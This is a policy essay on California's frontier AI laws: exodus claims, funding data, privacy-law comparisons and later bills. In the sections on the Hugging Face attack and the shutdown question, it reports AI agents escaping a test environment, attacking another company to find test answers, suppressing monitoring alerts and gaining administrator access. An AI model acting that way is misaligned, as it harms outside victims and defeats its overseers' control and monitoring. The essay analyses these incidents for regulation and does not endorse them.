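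Selling to Californians would probably have been enough to bring a company under most of the bill, as Wiener expected. Under a16z's approach, a court would have looked at where the company carried out the regulated activity. A company that trained its models in Texas might have escaped the duties that applied before training, such as writing a safety and security protocol. It would have had more trouble escaping the duties that applied before release, because a company that offers a model to Californians is acting at least partly in California.

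Warnings about an exodus often ran together four different things a company could do. The table shows roughly what each would have achieved.

| Response | If doing business in California was enough (Wiener) | If only conduct in California counted (a16z) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the headquarters | No escape | No escape if the development work stayed behind |
| Found the company elsewhere | No escape if it sold to Californians | Escape from the duties before training; release duties uncertain |
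| Train models elsewhere | No escape | The same |
| Withhold a model from Californians | No escape if the company did other business in the state | Little help if it still developed the model in California |

A company would have had to leave California and stop doing business there to be sure of escaping SB 1047. For Google or OpenAI, that would have meant giving up a market of 39 million people to avoid duties, most of which they had already promised to carry out.

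Training elsewhere is the easiest of the four because the researchers don't have to move. Companies were also doing it anyway, to get land and electricity. xAI trained Grok-3 in Memphis while its headquarters was in the Bay Area, and OpenAI's largest data center project is in Abilene, Texas. If SB 1047 had pushed a few more training runs out of state, California would have lost much less than it would have by losing the people who design them.

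a16z gave one specific reason why developers would want to work elsewhere. It said that nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered, so every model would need a "kill switch", which hackers could exploit like a backdoor in encrypted software. But a developer plans its computing budget before it starts training, so it would usually know whether it was going to pass 10^26 operations and $100 million. A company can also already turn off a model that runs on its own servers, which is most of what the bill's shutdown duty required.

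Midha predicted that "most startups" would have to relocate because small teams would struggle to work out which costs, such as salaries, data or earlier training runs, counted toward the $100 million. The enrolled text settled this by counting only the cost of computing power, and most startups would have had no duties under the bill anyway.

Chamber of Progress warned that departing companies would take their tax revenue with them. This is true of the income tax their employees pay, which matters a great deal to California, but less true of the state's corporate income tax, which depends mainly on the share of a company's sales made in California rather than on where its executives work.

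### Who moved, and what reasons did they give?

Elon Musk announced the best-known departure of 2024 in July, while the Assembly was considering SB 1047. SpaceX and the social media company X would move to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk says he's moving SpaceX, X headquarters from California to Texas*. Musk called a new law about schools and children's gender identity the "final straw". AI regulation was evidently not his reason for leaving, because he publicly supported SB 1047 in August.

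SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, so one of the largest frontier developers now belongs to a company headquartered in Texas. SB 53 had just taken effect, but SpaceX had announced its move long before Wiener introduced the bill. A company can also keep operations in California after moving its headquarters. Tesla moved to Austin in 2021 but still had major facilities in the Bay Area when The Information wrote about Musk's plans for X and SpaceX.

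Some smaller AI companies have moved too. Cognigy, which makes AI agents for customer service, announced in April 2025 that it was moving its headquarters and 50 employees from San Francisco to Plano, Texas. Talk Radio 1190's *AI Startup Ditches California for Pro-Business Texas* (2025) quoted Cognigy's chief executive calling the Dallas area an "emerging tech hub". Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 more than six months earlier and SB 53 had not passed, so California had no frontier AI law for Cognigy to escape.

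Dynatomics, an AI startup backed by Google cofounder Larry Page, filed papers to move to a suburb of Dallas–Fort Worth while expanding in California. It filed on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, but The Real Deal's *Larry Page plots Texas HQ for AI startup* (2026) described the filing as part of Page's "tax shuffle" and reported that Dynatomics had leased 73,000 square feet of research space in Palo Alto.

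The tax was a proposed levy on the wealth of California's billionaires, which would apply to people who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. SB 53 took effect the same day, so simply comparing departures before and after that date can't separate the effects of the two. The stated reasons point to the tax. According to heise online's *Strict Laws and Wealth Tax*, the proposal led Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, to move many companies, including ones that manage their yachts, and led the investor Peter Thiel to move Thiel Capital to Miami. Altus (2026), in *Silicon Valley elite shift record wealth to build Florida's new 'tech capital'*, gave tax savings and quality of life as the reasons for such moves.

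OpenAI has come closer than these companies to treating regulation as a reason to leave. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked its restructuring plan. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The dispute concerned its nonprofit status, but it suggests that a frontier developer might consider moving if a state threatened something important enough to it.

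California had the largest net loss of corporate headquarters of any state in the first months of 2026, according to VCPost's *Texas Dominates Corporate Relocations in 2026 as California Suffers Steep Headquarters Losses* (2026). That count covers all industries and comes from consultants' reports and company announcements, because no government agency keeps a complete tally. Companies that moved to Texas wanted lower taxes and lighter regulation of many kinds, so the count is weak evidence about the effects of AI law.

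a16z had also pointed to earlier departures, but its examples were mixed. It listed Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major facilities elsewhere. Apple had planned a campus in North Carolina and kept its headquarters in Cupertino. The article a16z cited about HP was about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company, which moved to Houston to save costs and recruit staff.

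### Did investors and founders go elsewhere?

Far more companies are founded each year than move, so a law could do more damage by discouraging new companies than by driving existing ones away. Venture capital data is the easiest place to look for this effect. Axios (2026) reported PitchBook and NVCA figures for California's share of the national total, and Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* gives PitchBook's total for 2026. For younger companies, CryptoRank's *The Seed Funding Boom Is Concentrating Capital* republished Crunchbase's figures on seed funding, and Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* covers the smaller investments made before the seed stage. All of these figures include companies outside AI.

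| Share of US total | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture dollars, California | 46.9% | 54.2% | 62% | Over 75%, by August | Axios; Foley & Lardner for 2026 |
| Venture deals, California | 29.1% | 31.7% | 31.5% | – | Axios |
| Seed dollars, Bay Area | 28% | 33% | 45% | – | CryptoRank |
| Pre-seed dollars, California (second quarter) | – | – | 42.9% | 52% | Carta |

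Funding figures show no sign of an exodus from California. The state's share of startup funding grew while SB 1047 was before the Legislature, after the veto, and again after SB 53 took effect. Its share of funding for AI companies alone was 80 percent in 2025, the highest Crunchbase had recorded, according to CryptoRank's *What's Fueling California's Record Run For Startup Funding?*.

They don't show that California became more attractive, though, because the AI boom would have raised its share anyway. SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026) reported that AI companies took 86 percent of American venture money in the first half of 2026. Suppose California gets 80 percent of AI money, as it did in 2025, and 40 percent of everything else (an invented figure). If AI grows from half of all venture capital to 86 percent, California's overall share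 rises from 60 to about 74 percent, even if no company moves and no founder changes their mind about where to locate.

A few giant deals also account for much of the money. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026) reported that rounds of $100 million or more made up 77 percent of the world's AI funding in 2025. The Bay Area took about 60 percent of all AI funding but only 22 percent of deals. We may not learn much about where the next hundred founders will go from a $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

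The number of deals is a better guide to whether companies are leaving, and California's share barely changed between 2024 and 2025. In the year to mid-2026, San Francisco's deal count fell by 11 percent while its funding more than doubled, according to J.P. Morgan's *Innovation Economy Update*. The fall is not clear evidence of harm from SB 53, because New York's count also fell by 11 percent. Los Angeles's fell by 14 percent, Austin's was flat and Miami's rose by 3 percent.

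Pre-seed funding offers the most direct comparison before and after SB 53 took effect. California's share of this funding rose by about nine percentage points from the second quarter of 2025 to the same quarter of 2026. But the average pre-seed round was about $276,000, so hardly any of these startups could have trained a frontier model. The figures can show whether the law frightened founders, but they don't measure how heavily it burdened the companies it covered.

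Other places have also grown. Wiener wrote that as centers of innovation, "Miami and Austin are not a thing". Pre-seed funding in Austin has since risen from $43 million to $227 million in a year, but is still less than a fifth of the Bay Area's $1.26 billion. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) also noted that AI startups were gradually spreading around the country, although over 70 percent of North American AI venture funding went to the Bay Area.

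If founders were leaving California because of SB 53, they don't seem to have gone to New York or Boston. The Northeast's share of startup funding on Carta's platform did reach a three-year high of 33.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025, right after Newsom signed the law, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets*. But by the second quarter of 2026, the region's share of pre-seed funding had fallen to 18 percent, from 27.4 percent a year earlier.

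*As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reported in December that New York had passed the Bay Area in the number of funds closed by newer venture capital managers, for the first time in 20 years. But this count reflects where investors set up their funds, and they can invest in California from anywhere.

Comparing shares is safer than comparing totals, especially for late 2026. *Rocket fuel* (Bishop 2026) reports that American venture funding fell by 40 percent in the third quarter from the quarter before, so a fall in California's total that autumn would not be good evidence against SB 53.

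Venture funding is also an imperfect measure of jobs. A startup in San Francisco can raise $1 billion and spend most of it on chips in Texas. a16z correctly pointed out that San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, while Wiener was saying that San Francisco had come "roaring back". Those losses came before SB 1047 existed, during a national wave of technology layoffs. Since then, San Francisco companies have raised a record $116.94 billion in one year, and The Registry's *San Francisco VC Funding Tops $43.8 Billion in Early 2026* linked the largest AI deals to changes in the city's office market.

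High housing costs and taxes have given companies reasons to leave California for decades, but the state has remained the center of the industry because its engineers, universities and investors are hard to find together anywhere else. An AI law would have had to add a large burden to outweigh that advantage.

Stock prices are a poor measure of how investors expected SB 1047 to affect AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private in 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent, was worth about $2 trillion, so an ordinary daily movement of 1 percent was $20 billion, far more than any plausible cost of complying with the bill. Newsom also vetoed the bill on a Sunday, when markets were closed, so any reaction would have been mixed with reactions to the weekend's other news.

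### What happened under privacy laws

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers better evidence that a technology law can reduce investment. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the European Union with American ones before and after that date. Relative to the American companies, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent.

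The shift in investment away from European startups is a problem for Wiener's argument, because the GDPR also applies to American companies that serve people in Europe. A company that moves from Berlin to Boston still has to comply if it serves people there. One likely reason for the shift is that an American startup can begin with customers at home and put off Europe until it is bigger, while a European startup usually has to comply from the start.

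A startup in Texas could not have avoided SB 1047 as easily by staying out of California, since few American software companies exclude the most populous state when they launch. The GDPR also applies to businesses of almost any size that handle personal data, while SB 1047 covered only developers of extremely expensive models. The study therefore shows that a law can harm local companies even if it also applies to companies elsewhere, but it is a poor guide to how much harm SB 1047 would have done.

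The GDPR also reduced the number of products without companies having to move. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of those apps had few users, but developers could not know in advance which new ones would succeed. The comparable loss under SB 1047 would have been models that companies never trained or released, and a list of relocated headquarters would not include them.

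California's own privacy law, passed in 2018 and in force since 2020, is a closer comparison but harder to learn from. California had 47.2 percent of American venture dollars in 2015 and 46.9 percent in 2023, which doesn't suggest that investors left. Its share of deals fell from 32.5 to 29.1 percent before rising to 31.5 percent in 2025. Remote work, the pandemic and higher interest rates all affected investment in those years, so neither change can be attributed to the privacy law.

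### Would companies have withheld products from Californians?

a16z argued that developers might cut California off, as Apple and Meta had recently done to the European Union. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay several features there, including its AI system, Apple Intelligence. In July, Meta said it would not release its next Llama models that could handle images as well as text.

These were real losses for European users, but neither company was responding to an AI safety law. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to make its products work with competitors' products. Meta's dispute was mainly about whether privacy law allowed it to train AI on Europeans' posts. a16z connected the two cases to SB 1047 by noting that the bill's definition of AI followed the one in the EU's AI Act, but that definition hadn't caused either problem.

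Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, less than a year after the announcement, and Meta launched its AI assistant there at about the same time. But Meta's licenses for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 kept companies based in the EU from using the image-reading models directly. A company can keep a product out of a large market for a long time, particularly a product it gives away.

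Companies have also withheld products from single American states. Illinois lets people sue over the collection of their facial data without consent. Sony has not sold its robot dog Aibo there, and in 2018 Google blocked users in Illinois and Texas from a feature that matched their selfies with famous paintings. These were minor products, though, and the companies lost very little by withholding them. A frontier developer that withheld its best model from California would have lost many of its most important customers, including thousands of software companies.

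The AI Act itself is a closer comparison. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice and continued to sell their models in Europe. The European Union has more than ten times as many people as California, so companies have more to lose by leaving it, but their behavior shows that they will accept broadly similar rules to stay in a valuable market.

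### Why staying under SB 53 proves little about SB 1047

Most of the frontier developers that were in California when SB 53 took effect have stayed. This counts against the broadest version of the warning, that any state law on AI safety would drive the industry away. It is weaker evidence about the effect SB 1047 would have had, because that bill was much more demanding.

A company might reasonably have stayed in California under SB 53 but at least considered leaving under SB 1047, because the penalties were so different. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving 1,000 employees would cost $50,000 each, or $50 million in all. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so the company would have to avoid 50 maximum fines to recover the cost of moving. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $500 million on computing power for one model could have been fined $50 million for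 a first violation, and the bill set no limit on damages.

SB 53 took effect less than a year ago, which is a short time for a company to decide to leave the state. Companies sign office leases for many years, and their employees have homes and children in school. If founders were slowly becoming less willing to start AI companies in California, the investment boom could hide this for some time.

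The calculation about fines also assumes that moving would have freed the company from the law. SB 53, like SB 1047, defines a developer without mentioning its location, so companies may be staying partly because they would gain nothing by leaving. The same would have been true under SB 1047 if Wiener was right about its reach. This is a better reason to doubt the predicted exodus than the funding figures, but it depends on how far SB 1047 reached, which no court ever had to decide.

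## What the 2025 law has caught and missed in its first year

SB 53 gave AI companies little reason to leave California because it requires little of them. The drawback became clear in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked another company, and the state concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Over the following months, Newsom revived ideas he had vetoed in 2024, and in December legislators introduced bills that go well beyond SB 1047.

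### A mostly confidential record

Since January 1, 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic published one in December 2025 that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the risk of losing control of its own models. Developers also have to publish a report on each new model. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) pointed out that they must adjust their personnel policies to fit the whistleblower rules. All this was probably modest work for a company that had already published a safety policy.

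The more revealing documents, incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, are confidential. They go to the Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incident reports the office has received, if any.

Employees could fill some of this gap, but the law gives them limited help. According to Regulatory Oversight, a whistleblower who wins in court can get an injunction and attorneys' fees, but no compensation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection.

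In February 2026, Fortune reported the first prominent accusation under SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous. A weakness of holding companies to their own documents is that vague wording makes violations harder to catch.

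Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this kind of enforcement. It argued that the state had no systematic way to check compliance, so it would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's comment that the law he had just signed "does a little, not enough".

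Two assessments published in the fall of 2026 were more favorable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues called SB 53 a "critical first step" but focused more on what was missing. They thought California still had to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

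Some contributors to the Carnegie report have an interest in the outcome. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services. Their call for better incident reporting still looks sound. It also fits the American Enterprise Institute's position, since a duty to report serious failures to the state is a transparency rule and doesn't prescribe how anyone builds a model.

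### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them. About 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) then attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test.

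OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and learned about the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents.

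Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's conclusion that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
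- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The state's conclusion is easy to defend on the first three. Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion at which property loss counts as catastrophic. The conclusion is harder to defend on the fourth, because OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would evade its own controls, so the exception for tests might not have applied. But a model can escape without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have had to find that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

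A later disclosure fits the fourth kind better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also sent the state a confidential report about this.

### What SB 1047 would have required

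SB 1047 defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways, whether or not anyone was injured. Two of the four match the July attack. The models acted without a user's request, since OpenAI had asked them to hack but not to hack Hugging Face, and a technical control failed critically.

OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack only revealed a risk that already existed, and that five datasets fall far short of $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. A court would probably have disagreed, because for more than two days, hundreds of agents that could break into outside networks were beyond their developer's control, making a much worse attack more likely.

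| Question about the July attack | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have to report it? | No, according to the state | Probably, within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Did OpenAI need an outside audit? | No | Yes, every year from 2026, with or without an incident |
| Did OpenAI need to be able to shut the models down? | No | Yes, before training began |
| Could the state have fined OpenAI? | Only for something else, such as breaking its framework | Yes, if a breach of one of its duties caused harm |

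None of this shows that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its cybersecurity duty mainly concerned unauthorized access to a model rather than containment of the model itself. Its pre-release duties did not apply to a model that a company was only training or evaluating. An auditor might have noticed a poorly secured test environment, but OpenAI's first annual audit might not have been finished by July, and the bill set no containment standard for the auditor to apply.

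SB 1047's shutdown duty would have helped only if OpenAI had known there was something to shut down. If the complaint is right, OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face called. The bill would have required a developer to specify when it would order a shutdown, which might have led OpenAI to watch its tests more closely, but a company that is able to shut a model down can still fail to notice that it needs to.

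The reporting duty could have made a difference earlier. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident once they learned enough to reasonably believe it had happened, so that period might have begun with the warning signs Bonta describes, before the agents reached Hugging Face. Even then, the attorney general would have had to understand the report and act on it within days, and no office in California had much practice at that.

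SB 1047's clearest benefit would have come after incidents occurred. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 50 incidents that were not public. Some were probably too minor to meet the bill's definition, but the state would have learned of the serious ones within days instead of having to ask.

### Suing under older laws

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena, described in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Fifteen states had formed their own coalition to demand information about the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

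The title page of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. The omission is a little surprising, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires a large developer to follow its published framework. But some of those internal policies may not be part of the framework, and the main penalty under SB 53 is a fine. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits.

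The fines Bonta is seeking are small individually, at $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

It could be much larger if the court counts misleading statements or misled customers separately.

Opponents of SB 1047 can cite this lawsuit as evidence that California already had laws it could use against a careless developer. But Bonta has to persuade a court that testing AI models unsafely is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a whole community. That claim is much less certain to succeed than one based on a duty that legislators wrote for AI developers. Under SB 1047, Bonta could also have demanded OpenAI's unredacted safety protocol without first opening an investigation.

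OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps. But if every lab has the problem, that is a good reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

### Was the narrower law a mistake?

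Pho reported that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of waiting for a narrower law. Wiener has the stronger argument on incident reporting, because SB 1047's broader definition would probably have covered the July attack, and the 2025 law's narrower one did not. Wiener had agreed to the narrower definition, but only after Newsom vetoed the broader one.

Newsom's defenders reply that laws can be built up in stages. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as having set "baseline requirements", and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies. The text of SB 1047 partly supports this view. Its drafters worried about stolen weights and people misusing models, and they included no specific duty to contain a model during testing. Legislators would have written a different bill if they had seen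 the July attack first.

That argument supports passing a modest law first more than it supports leaving out incident reports, because reports help a state find gaps in its first law. In this case, California found out because the victim noticed and the attacker's developer went public.

In August OpenAI also asked for changes, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin 2026) described this as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but the legislative committee's September 2025 list of SB 53's opponents did not name OpenAI.

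### Could developers have built an off switch?

In 2024, a16z and others attacked SB 1047's shutdown duty as dangerous or impossible to meet. OpenAI has since shown that it can do both parts of what the bill called a full shutdown, at least for its frontier research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

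This doesn't prove that every developer could have done it in 2024. But stopping jobs on computers you own is an ordinary part of running a data center, and 35 seconds is far faster than the "prompt" shutdown the bill required, so the claim that the duty was infeasible was wrong for models that stay on a company's servers. OpenAI's system would not help with downloaded copies of open-weight models, but the enrolled bill didn't cover those.

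A model that many businesses depend on is harder to switch off than a research job, because a hospital or a power company might be using it. SB 1047 would have required developers to take that into account. A capable model might also interfere with its own off switch. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator-level access to critical parts of the company's systems. That risk makes an off switch more necessary, but developers also have to protect the switch from their own models, a problem that few people on either side discussed in 2024.

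### Newsom's order and what followed

On September 18, 2026, two years after his "chilling effect" remarks, Newsom issued an executive order on AI. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) promoted it as a step toward "an AI kill switch". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that it brought back parts of the bill he had vetoed. In the order, Newsom cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, as well as AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures.

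The order directed state agencies to speed up work on two laws Newsom had signed that month. SB 813 establishes the voluntary system for assessing models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The laws address one weakness of SB 1047, the lack of settled rules for the first auditors, but neither is equivalent to that bill's annual audit.

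Newsom also asked a new group of experts for recommendations: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state published the results on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have California:

- set minimum safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting companies write their own;
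- require independent testing during training, development and release;
- expand incident reporting and require verified plans for containing and shutting down models;
- give the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

The emergency power goes further than anything in SB 1047. That bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the attorney general needed a court to force them to do it. The first recommendation is also broader than SB 1047, if "all" is meant literally. A startup adapting someone else's model had no direct duties under SB 1047 but might have some under a rule for every AI company.

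Safety advocates liked the plan. *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI calling it "super useful" and reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office.

Legislators acted first, introducing several bills on December 7. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two of them closely. AB 1, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. It would place independent evaluators inside frontier companies, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and add a section on emergency shutdowns. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current one. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that SB 1047 would probably have missed, would exceed that threshold. So would some much cheaper models from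 startups, so the law's revenue test would matter more. Mowshowitz expects the serious restrictions to apply only to frontier labs.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, is more aggressive. White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that developers would have to publish monthly accounts of how they divide computing power between safety research and other work, and have independent evaluators verify them. The state could limit the release of frontier models and the computing power companies use for recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz wrote that the bill could seriously slow AI progress and was meant to. He supports it, but says he would not have supported a similar bill a year earlier. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

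Bonta is sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, and some OpenAI employees have personally endorsed them. Heavier regulation may now be coming, which opponents of SB 1047 warned in 2024 that the bill would lead to. SB 1047 cannot have caused it, since the bill never became law. Supporters of AB 1 and SB 27 attribute the heavier regulation to the incidents of 2026 and the speed of AI progress.

### Has California created a patchwork?

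In its 2024 letter, OpenAI argued that federal rules would be better than a "patchwork of state laws". Three states now have laws on frontier models. After California passed SB 53, New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois followed in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute groups the three laws together because each relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired the other two.

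So far, states seem to be copying California more than creating a patchwork. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble SB 53 more closely and use the same $500 million revenue test. The laws still differ in some ways. For example, New York will require an incident report within 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027, while California allows 15 days. But a company can meet the shorter deadline in both states, and one well-written framework could probably satisfy all three with small changes.

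The December bills would make the warning more plausible. A company can send different reports to different states, but it trains a model only once, so a California limit on computing power could affect a product sold in every state. If New York chose a different limit, the company would have to follow the stricter one or move some of its work.

Federal officials have tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 Congress rejected a proposed ban on state AI regulation, and the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into overriding state laws. When a similar proposal came up for a defense bill, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). President Trump signed an executive order on AI that December (The Signal, *Newsom signs order requiring AI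 companies to prevent misuse*, 2026). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

Congress had still not agreed on AI safety rules when California's legislators introduced their new bills, so Wiener's doubts about waiting for federal action have proved well founded. Lofgren and Eshoo reasonably argued that catastrophic risks needed a national law, but the veto of SB 1047 did not lead to one.

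Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The difference greatly affects the bills now before the Legislature. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, companies would have a single national rule, but under that rule OpenAI did not have to report the July attack.
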